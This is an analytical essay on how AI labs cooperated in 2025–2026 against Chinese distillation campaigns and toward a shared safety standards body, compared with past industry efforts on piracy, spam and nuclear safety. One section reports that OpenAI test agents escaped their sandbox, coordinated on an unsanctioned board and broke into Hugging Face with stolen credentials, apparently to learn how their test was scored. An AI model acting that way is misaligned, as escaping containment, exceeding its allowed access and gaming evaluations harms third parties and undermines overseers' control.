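On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download for free. Many people called it a Sputnik moment for American AI, as Just Security recalled a year later. OpenAI soon began raising concerns privately and investigated with Microsoft whether DeepSeek had improperly obtained its data. Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's systems in 2024, according to ThreatBeat's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

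OpenAI tried to stop the copying by cracking down on users who broke its terms, much as software publishers had first tried copy protection. On 12 February 2026 it told a congressional committee that the copying had continued and become more sophisticated (Taipei Times, 2026). Accounts linked to DeepSeek's employees had used outside routing services to hide where their requests came from.

Google published its own findings the same day. In one campaign, someone sent its Gemini models more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce their reasoning in languages other than English. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) blamed private companies and researchers around the world without naming any.

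Anthropic did name companies. On 23 February it reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions |
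| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach. Anthropic instead looked for near-identical prompts arriving from hundreds of accounts at once, and for shared payment methods and timing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

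DeepSeek had caused the original alarm but accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that R1's developers are thought to have used at one stage of its training. But if each company's exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek's would total only about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than that stage required, and MiniMax's would total at least 120 billion. These totals include only the copying that Anthropic detected.

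### When did the clock start?

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. The report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), which reprinted part of the story.

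| Starting point | End point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety:** the Forum's launch, July 2023 | Signed agreement, March 2025 | 20 months |
| **Copying:** Microsoft's observations, some time in 2024 | Bloomberg's report, April 2026 | 15 to 27 months |
| **Copying:** release of R1, January 2025 | Bloomberg's report, April 2026 | 14½ months |
| **Copying:** Google's and OpenAI's disclosures, February 2026 | Bloomberg's report, April 2026 | Under 2 months |

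The shortest figure is the least informative because companies choose when to disclose a problem, and these three had probably begun to cooperate before they disclosed this one. Anthropic wrote on 23 February that it was already sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, and that industry partners had helped it identify some of the culprits. Cooperation on copying therefore began at least six weeks before Bloomberg reported it, and at most 13 months after R1.

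R1's release is a better starting point because OpenAI was raising concerns within weeks of it. But the table starts timing safety cooperation after the companies had already founded an organisation, whereas timing from R1 starts with the threat. A fairer comparison would time both from a threat. If misuse became a serious concern with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the members took 28 months to agree to share information about it, roughly twice as long as for copying.

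Even so, the companies did not have to build a new channel to cooperate against copying. They had spent a year on the legal groundwork for the safety agreement, which they signed two months after R1 came out. The agreement gave them a channel with protocols for sharing information confidentially, but the first public sign that they were cooperating against copying came almost 11 months later. The commercial threat may well have moved them faster, but they also benefited from their safety work.

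All the members signed the safety agreement, but Bloomberg named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as sharing information about copying. Those three had published evidence of attacks on their own models. Amazon and Microsoft also run cloud services that rent out other companies' models, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, so they have less reason than a lab to protect any one model's lead.

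### Identifying copiers and stopping them

Two months after Bloomberg's report, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, described much more limited cooperation. On 4 June 2026, he testified to the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity that antitrust worries had kept members from discussing any countermeasures. He was answering a congressman who had asked what the United States should do to avoid depending on Chinese models, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

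Meserole's remark does not contradict Bloomberg's report that the companies were sharing information to detect copying, because labs can tell each other which accounts look suspicious without agreeing on what to do about them. He also spoke only for the Forum, so members may have discussed countermeasures privately. The remark does not appear in the statement he submitted beforehand, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), in which he asked for clearer antitrust guidance and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He therefore had a reason to stress the legal obstacle, but he was under oath and the admission did not make his organisation look good.

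Sharing evidence is useful because no lab sees a whole copying campaign. Suppose each lab investigates any group of more than 50,000 similar prompts, and a copier who wants 120,000 answers divides its prompts equally among three labs. Each lab sees 40,000 and none investigates, although together they would see all 120,000. CNAS proposed a database modelled on the one platforms use for terrorist videos, in which companies would compare hashes of suspicious prompts without revealing the text. Copiers can reword their prompts, however, so the labs would need a method that recognises near matches, as PhotoDNA does for pictures.

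The Stored Communications Act is another obstacle because it restricts what providers can disclose about their customers, and CNAS considers it unclear how the act applies to this kind of sharing. Cloud companies' own promises can also limit sharing. Amazon, for instance, guarantees that it will not pass users' prompts or the models' replies to the companies that built the models. If a copier uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic may see little or nothing of the copier's activity.

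A stronger defence would be to limit each new model to trusted customers at first, which would delay copying. Just Security discussed this option in August 2026. If several labs have comparable models, a copier needs access to only one, so all of those labs would have to limit access. This mutual restraint would require each lab to give up early sales. The antitrust bill introduced that July would protect such an agreement, but each lab would still be tempted to break it to gain customers.

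Within ten weeks of the companies' disclosures, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to punish foreign copiers, and the White House had issued a memorandum promising to help companies defend themselves. Officials had pressed the companies to make commitments on safety, but on copying they mostly offered protection. In October, lawmakers from both parties were still proposing a bill that would have the government write guidance on distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). One sponsor argued that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewarded theft over innovation.

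The sharing does not appear to have stopped the copying. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, has said Moonshot distilled Fable, a newer Anthropic model, to develop its Kimi K3.

### Is copying a commercial threat or a security threat?

American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's story. In its February report, Google called it a form of intellectual property theft and said these attacks mainly put developers and companies that provide AI services at risk, and not usually ordinary users.

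Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum put more emphasis on public safety. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's disclosure, the Forum warned that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. This can easily happen, because if a copier collects a million good answers about code and no refusals of dangerous requests, its model learns to write code but not to refuse. Once the copier publishes the model's weights, nobody can ban users who misuse it, and users can cheaply remove any safety training it has.

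How much danger this adds depends on how much Chinese developers gain from copying, which nobody outside those companies can measure. Meserole told Congress that the gap between American and foreign models had shrunk to between four and six months, from between 12 and 18, and that he did not think distillation was unrelated. Toner thought copying was probably not the main cause, since Chinese researchers are innovative and have other ways to obtain American technology. CNAS considers the threat serious but accepts that measuring the effect would require training a Chinese company's model twice, with and without the copied data.

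Describing copying as a security threat may also have made it easier to discuss. The Forum limits its information sharing to risks to national security and public safety, partly to satisfy antitrust lawyers. Competitors who met to protect their profits would be in a weaker legal position. The security concern can be sincere even if it also helps legally.

The labs' other lobbying does not settle whether safety or commercial interest matters more to them. A downloadable model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not its developer copied another company's model, so a company worried about misuse should object to both kinds. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the two companies have been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in general. But both sell access to closed models, and they would also gain customers if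 governments made it harder to offer a free alternative.

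## What pushed AI labs towards common safety standards in 2026?

The labs gave up little by sharing evidence about copiers, who were outsiders, but a common safety standard would apply to the labs' own models and could delay their release. Even so, on 24 September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three rivals were planning a body to set such standards, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The labs had started asking for common rules before July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, so the plan is probably not just a response to that incident.

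| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 June | The White House issues an executive order on AI, and OpenAI proposes a federal framework the next day |
| 17 June | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for a US-led coalition on AI standards |
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
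| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 24 September | The Information reports the plan for SAFA |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 9 November | Countries and companies sign the Paris Call |
| 12 and 16 November | Non-profit groups, then California, file lawsuits |

### What the labs wanted in June

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released its blueprint the same week Altman was meeting congressional leaders in Washington. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had also drafted their own bill.

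The same month, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate the most capable models as they do aircraft. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic had earlier supported weaker laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thought the evidence had changed, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had found thousands of security flaws. He was more worried about how people could misuse a model than about anything a model had done by itself.

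On 17 June he, Altman and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to write rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

The labs also had legal and commercial reasons to want clear rules. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Each company could meet these deadlines alone, so the laws explain the fuller frameworks better than they explain a joint body.

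Federal officials were also holding up products. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided its abilities resembled those of the Anthropic models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency. A lab that expects officials to stop a launch at short notice might well prefer a standard test it can prepare for.

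Hassabis made the most specific proposal. He wanted the United States to set up an organisation, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test the most powerful systems before their release. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese summary of the plans, dates his proposal to 14 July and notes that he did not want a new federal agency. FINRA is the brokerage industry's own regulator, which writes rules for its members, inspects them and fines them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. American law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business.

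### The break-in

While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, its agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to steal the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its report on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, according to METR. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges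 it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He was worried about what a group of more capable agents might do, and guessed that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He urged every leading AI company to behave as if the incident had been its own, and said that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

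The chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal. But their share prices fell, whereas Amodei wrote about future catastrophes and mentioned no loss to Anthropic. The break-in probably did not increase the labs' own share of the harm much, at least at first.

### Staff and chief executives

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

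The statement is weak evidence that employees forced their managers to act, because the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signers also addressed it to Washington, where the labs were already asking for rules. But it showed that people at rival companies shared a concern, which may have made it easier for executives to start talking.

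Resignations put more pressure on the companies. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, published a similar warning on 14 September, but by then the three labs had been talking for weeks.

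Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in, and the fact that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
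2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step would provide the inspections that the second needs. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and they sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay's call to slow down. But the talks about a standards body had begun earlier, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, so the essay cannot have started them.

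### How the labs lost their federal partner

The labs first planned a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a partnership between government and industry, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft did not win enough support within the administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer Chinese summary of the same reporting, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against a standards body, so both explanations could be true.

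The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Congress offered no alternative. Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that the company would support "whatever we can get through", but the House was about to recess until after the November elections, and Trump was calling the warnings about AI a "hoax".

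Unlike the internet providers that launched the Technology Coalition during hearings in Congress, the AI labs announced nothing until their federal plan had failed. Fear of a strict new federal law therefore doesn't explain SAFA well. State laws remained a concern, though, and an industry standard might help the labs argue that they don't need fifty different sets of rules. Companies can also ask for regulation to influence it.

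### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support independent testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and decide who is qualified to audit a lab. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. Its planners have not decided whether it should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubt CAISI has enough resources.

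The planners have discussed several people for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. SAFA may struggle to find advisers with no connection to the people it oversees, because the pool of experts is evidently small. METR, for example, investigated the break-in, and Amodei named it as the kind of group that could work inside the labs.

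Enforcement is the largest gap in SAFA's plan. Its planners have not said what would happen to a lab that failed a test or hid an incident. FINRA can threaten to expel a firm because the law makes membership a condition of doing business. Without such a law, a lab that left SAFA could keep selling its models, unless large customers or insurers insisted on SAFA's approval. Penalties that the labs imposed on one another could also raise antitrust problems, possibly even under the bill that Schiff and Banks introduced in July. On the five-step scale, the plan would reach a common standard and might reach joint enforcement.

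The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched it or chosen a chief executive.

### The case against a body run by the labs

Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also counts Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics. The labs can reply that they asked for federal oversight and the White House turned them down. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis says that funding should "likely mostly come from industry" because testing needs expensive experts and computing power. That is reasonable, but while FINRA's members also fund it, a federal agency reviews its rules and decisions. In June, Amodei said that if private organisations tested models, the government should authorise and inspect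 them. SAFA, as reported, would have no government inspector.

Smaller companies fear that the largest ones will write rules that keep them out, a form of regulatory capture. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too but objected to who would write them.

Testing costs would burden small labs more than large ones. If a full set of tests cost $10 million per model, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on testing one model, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20 percent. The planners propose testing only the most capable models, which would spare most start-ups. But SAFA would also decide which models count as the most capable, and a low threshold would burden its founders' competitors.

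Meta and most developers of open, downloadable models would probably be outside the first round of testing, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out avoids burdening them, but if a downloadable model reached a dangerous level of ability, SAFA would have no obvious way to test it before release unless the developer agreed.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained more generally that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. All three companies already belonged to the Forum. SAFA's supporters want it to be stronger than the Forum and to take part directly in testing, but that depends on powers they have not yet defined.

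### Two more agreements

Five days after the SAFA report, Trump and the leaders of large AI companies signed voluntary standards at the White House (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering whether to make the standards legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

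Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg had started thinking about the accord the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg then drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing. Within a week, the industry had two plans for overseeing itself, one from an executive who had opposed the other, whereas the email providers had agreed to test each other's designs.

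On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

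Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, Microsoft did the reverse, and OpenAI signed in both. Such promises are easy to make, and the companies' choices don't seem to reflect a consistent view of safety. Their relations with the two governments may explain the choices better.

### How much did the break-in change?

The lawsuits over AI safety came too late to explain SAFA. On 12 November, seven weeks after the plan became public, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They asked a San Francisco court to stop the development of the most advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices and the executives' own warnings. Four days later California sued OpenAI, alleging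 that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The labs' lawyers could have anticipated such cases, but the first lawsuit over the labs' cooperation, the consumers' antitrust case in September, accused them of agreeing to slow down. Legal risk therefore pushed the labs both towards and away from cooperating.

Investors may also have pushed AI labs towards common safety standards. Anthropic was close to a stock listing in September, and a company about to sell shares wants to avoid a scandal, but also wants to avoid promising to release its products more slowly.

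The break-in fits the dates better. On 15 September, Lehane mentioned several weeks of joint work. If that meant three to eight weeks, the labs started between 21 July and 25 August, which would be soon after the break-in. It would also be after Hassabis's proposal, which Gold's report credits with prompting the talks, so the dates alone cannot show which of the two prompted them. Since the same three executives had called for common standards in June, they would probably have discussed a standards body in any case, though perhaps later.

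Amodei's two essays offer a better comparison because he wrote about the same problem before and after the break-in. In June he wanted mandatory testing and thought it was too early for anything more drastic. In September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He attributes the change to the break-in and to AI's growing role in its own development. Anthropic was already worried about the second in June, so the break-in may explain much of the change.

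But SAFA's reported tasks are mostly those Amodei had asked for in June: testing, incident reports and qualified auditors. None of them limits how fast a lab can improve its models, even though a joint slowdown was the idea the break-in did most to strengthen. The break-in probably made the talks more urgent, and the White House's refusal to take part explains why the labs planned to go ahead without the government.

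## Do commercial threats bring cooperation sooner than safety concerns?

The AI labs had not launched their standards body by early December 2026, so that case has no end date yet. The other cases are far enough along to compare. In the table below, a "common rule" means a rule that several rivals applied at about the same time, with a penalty for breaking it.

| Threat | Who bore the loss at first | Widely known | First joint effort | First common rule with a penalty | Depth reached |
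|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software piracy | Publishers | Early 1980s | SPA, 1984; BSA, 1988 | None | Joint enforcement against outsiders |
| Music piracy | Record labels | Late 1990s | SDMI, 1998 | None | Part of a common standard |
| Spam | Email providers and users | 2001–2003 | Alliance, April 2003 | February 2024 | Common standard, which each provider enforces |
| Card fraud | Banks and merchants | Early 1990s | EMV '96 | October 2015 (US) | Common standard, which each network enforces |
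| Copying of AI models | AI labs | January 2025 | Sharing of evidence, by February 2026 | None | Sharing information |
| Security flaws | Vendors and users | November 1988 | CERT/CC, 1988 (government-funded); OIS, 2002 | None | Common standard, with short embargoes |
| Scam advertisements | Users | By 2022 | Online Fraud Charter, 2023 | None | Sharing information |
| Child abuse images | Children | 1996 (UK); by 2003 (US) | IWF, 1996; Technology Coalition, 2006 | None | Sharing information |
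| Terrorist material | The public | By 2016 | Shared database, December 2016 | None | Close to a common standard |
| Misuse of AI models | The public | November 2022 | Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | None | Sharing information |

Only spam and card fraud led to a common rule with a penalty. Google and Yahoo began enforcing sender authentication almost 21 years after the email alliance formed, and the American card networks shifted liability 19 years after the chip specification was published. Both times, a few large companies imposed the rule on others, either bulk email senders or the merchants and banks that used the card networks. Rivals did not penalise one another for selling a harmful product in any of the ten cases.

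### How the start date changes the answer

The time a group took depends on whether it is measured from the first clear sign of the problem or from the last event that pushed the companies to act. The next table gives both for seven efforts.

| Joint effort | Whose loss | Time from an early sign | Time from a late push |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSA, October 1988 | The firms' | About 4 years (founding of SPA) | 11 months (Hong Kong raid) |
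| Email alliance, April 2003 | The firms' and users' | About 2 years (spam at 8 percent of email) | Days (FTC conference) |
| Sharing evidence of AI copying, February 2026 | The firms' | 14 to 17 months (Microsoft's observations in autumn 2024) | 11 days (Google's and OpenAI's disclosures) |
| Financial Coalition, March 2006 | Outsiders' | About 4 years (Visa's first searches) | 8 months (Senator Shelby's meeting) |
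| Technology Coalition, June 2006 | Outsiders' | About 3 years (AOL's first signatures) | 1 month (request to keep users' records) |
| GIFCT, June 2017 | Outsiders' | At least 17 months (government pressure in 2016) | 4 days (EU leaders' call for a forum) |
| AI safety agreement, March 2025 | Outsiders' | 28 months (ChatGPT) | 20 months (promise to the White House) |

Counting from the early signs, the median time to cooperation is about two years for the three commercial threats and two years and eight months for the four harms to outsiders. Adding one more case would erase that eight-month lead. If banks' losses from copied cards were already clear in 1990, the chip specification took six years, and including it raises the commercial median to three years.

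Counting from the late pushes, cooperation took between a few days and 11 months in the commercial cases, and between four days and 20 months in the others. Cooperation still looks faster on average after commercial threats, but the companies partly chose the dates of those pushes. Google and OpenAI did so with their disclosures, whereas the providers in the Technology Coalition did not choose when Congress would question them.

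### Do commercial threats come first?

Comparing how the same companies responded to both kinds of threat is more reliable than comparing medians. AOL, EarthLink, Microsoft and Yahoo formed an alliance against spam in 2003 and one against child abuse images in 2006, although AOL had begun detecting such images by about 2003. Visa and MasterCard agreed on a chip for payment cards ten years before they joined the coalition against the sale of abuse images. The AI labs moved about twice as fast against copying as against misuse. All three comparisons suggest that commercial threats bring cooperation sooner, though the labs had already built their channel for safety.

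Some cases count against the idea that commercial threats bring cooperation sooner. Britain's internet providers set up the Internet Watch Foundation within seven weeks of the police threat, while software publishers spent about four years on their own remedies and a weak trade association. The AI labs founded the Frontier Model Forum 18 months before DeepSeek released R1, when they had little or no shared commercial loss. When the same firms face both kinds of threat at once, the commercial one usually brings cooperation first, but a specific threat from the police or a legislature can produce a joint body just as fast.

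### Do commercial threats work reliably?

The first table lists five commercial threats. The effort against music piracy collapsed, and a patent dispute delayed a common standard for fighting spam. Google would not sign the film studios' principles on copied videos, and Bloomberg named only three of the Forum's members as sharing evidence of AI copying.

These failures had more to do with the remedy required than with the size of the loss. As the piracy cases showed, rivals struggle to agree on a remedy that changes what each of them can sell. The largest companies also sometimes didn't need partners, as when Google dealt alone with the advertisers who left YouTube.

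### Do safety concerns work only through law, liability or reputation?

Microsoft gave PhotoDNA away in 2009, when American law did not require anyone to search for child sexual abuse images. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any obvious pressure. These examples show that firms do not cooperate only under commercial or legal pressure. But each involved one or two companies, and none of them gave up any sales.

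Larger groups of companies needed more outside pressure to cooperate. Before the 2020s, the joint bodies against child abuse and terrorist material formed soon after someone with legal power made a specific demand. From the 2020s on, the timing is harder to interpret. Where companies earned money from the harm, even a joint charter changed little. Meta verified its advertisers in Taiwan once the expected fines exceeded its profits there.

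### Do Not Track

All the efforts in these tables produced something that lasted long enough for people to study, which makes cooperation look easier than it is. Do Not Track, an attempt to let people refuse online tracking, shows the difficulty. Advertising companies record which websites a person visits and use that record to choose advertisements. A browser with Do Not Track switched on would add a short line to every page request, asking the site not to do this. Nothing technical enforced the request, so it depended on websites and advertising companies choosing to honour it.

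Microsoft added the Do Not Track signal to its browser in March 2011, Apple in April 2011 and Google in November 2012. Adding it cost browser makers almost nothing. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, formed a working group of companies and privacy advocates to define what the signal meant and how sites should respond to it.

A site that obeyed Do Not Track requests would earn less from each visitor than a competitor that did not, and many publishers, including news outlets, relied on advertising for income (University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020)). In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade group, walked out of the talks on a Do Not Track standard (Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*). Peter Swire, who co-chaired the talks, had left the same month. Microsoft, which earned most of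 its money from software, wanted to continue.

By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The W3C group closed in January 2019, after more than seven years, because too few companies had put the standard into practice and none had shown signs of planning to (W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*). Apple removed the setting from its browser a month later. The signal had become a small privacy risk, because a site could combine the setting with other browser details to recognise users.

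The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, did not save the project. W3C had let the group discuss how the signal might help sites obtain the consent that European law required. But each site could ask visitors for consent with its own notice, so the law gave companies no reason to act together. Other legal threats may also prompt companies to act separately, including the deadlines that led each AI lab to write a fuller safety framework.

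### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Industries with deadly accidents offer a better test of whether safety can move companies quickly. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, nine months later, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Firms took longer to cooperate in response to most of the commercial threats.

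The utilities' executives explained themselves to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the following March. According to the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), INPO's chairman, William Lee, said that many in the industry had seen the need by April and May 1979, and that they had previously equated obeying the regulations with being safe. "We now clearly understand our interdependence one with the other," he said. Joseph Rees expressed the same idea in the title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other*.

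An accident at one plant could hurt every other owner. The public and politicians could turn against all reactors, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The NRC could order costly changes at every plant. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also lets the government charge the owners of all reactors towards the damage from an accident at one. The blogger Devanney argues that this made the plants one another's insurers and was the real reason for INPO. He has a strong opinion to defend, but INPO's founders did plan a link to insurance from the start.

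The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a model for oil companies, described how the system worked:

1. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were employees of other utilities on loan for that inspection, and another third were on longer loans from the industry.
2. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5.
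3. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out the grades. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot.
4. The utilities' joint insurance company looked at the grades and charged lower premiums for better sites. It also required owners to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight.
5. If INPO found a serious problem at a plant, it told the NRC.

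In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious faults at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy the inspectors. INPO had the expertise to judge the plant but not the power to close it, and the regulator, the NRC, then ordered it to shut. INPO attacked the company's plan for reopening the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

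Unexpected shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell sharply after the 1980s. The NRC gave INPO part of the credit, but nobody can separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC's own rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has sometimes accused INPO of inspecting too gently and has questioned whether the industry should pay its own inspectors. The utilities were also unusual rivals because regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety did not risk losing customers to a cheaper one. Safer plants also ran more reliably, which saved money.

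### The chemical industry after Bhopal

Chemical makers took longer to cooperate, even though their accident was worse. Canadian companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, within about a year of the gas leak at Bhopal. The American Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it only in October 1989, nearly five years after the leak. By then the industry had a serious reputation problem. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public that viewed it favourably fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

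The association required its members, about 180 companies, to adopt more than 100 management practices but did not tell them how much pollution to cut. Members assessed their own progress, and a board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." By the late 1990s, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

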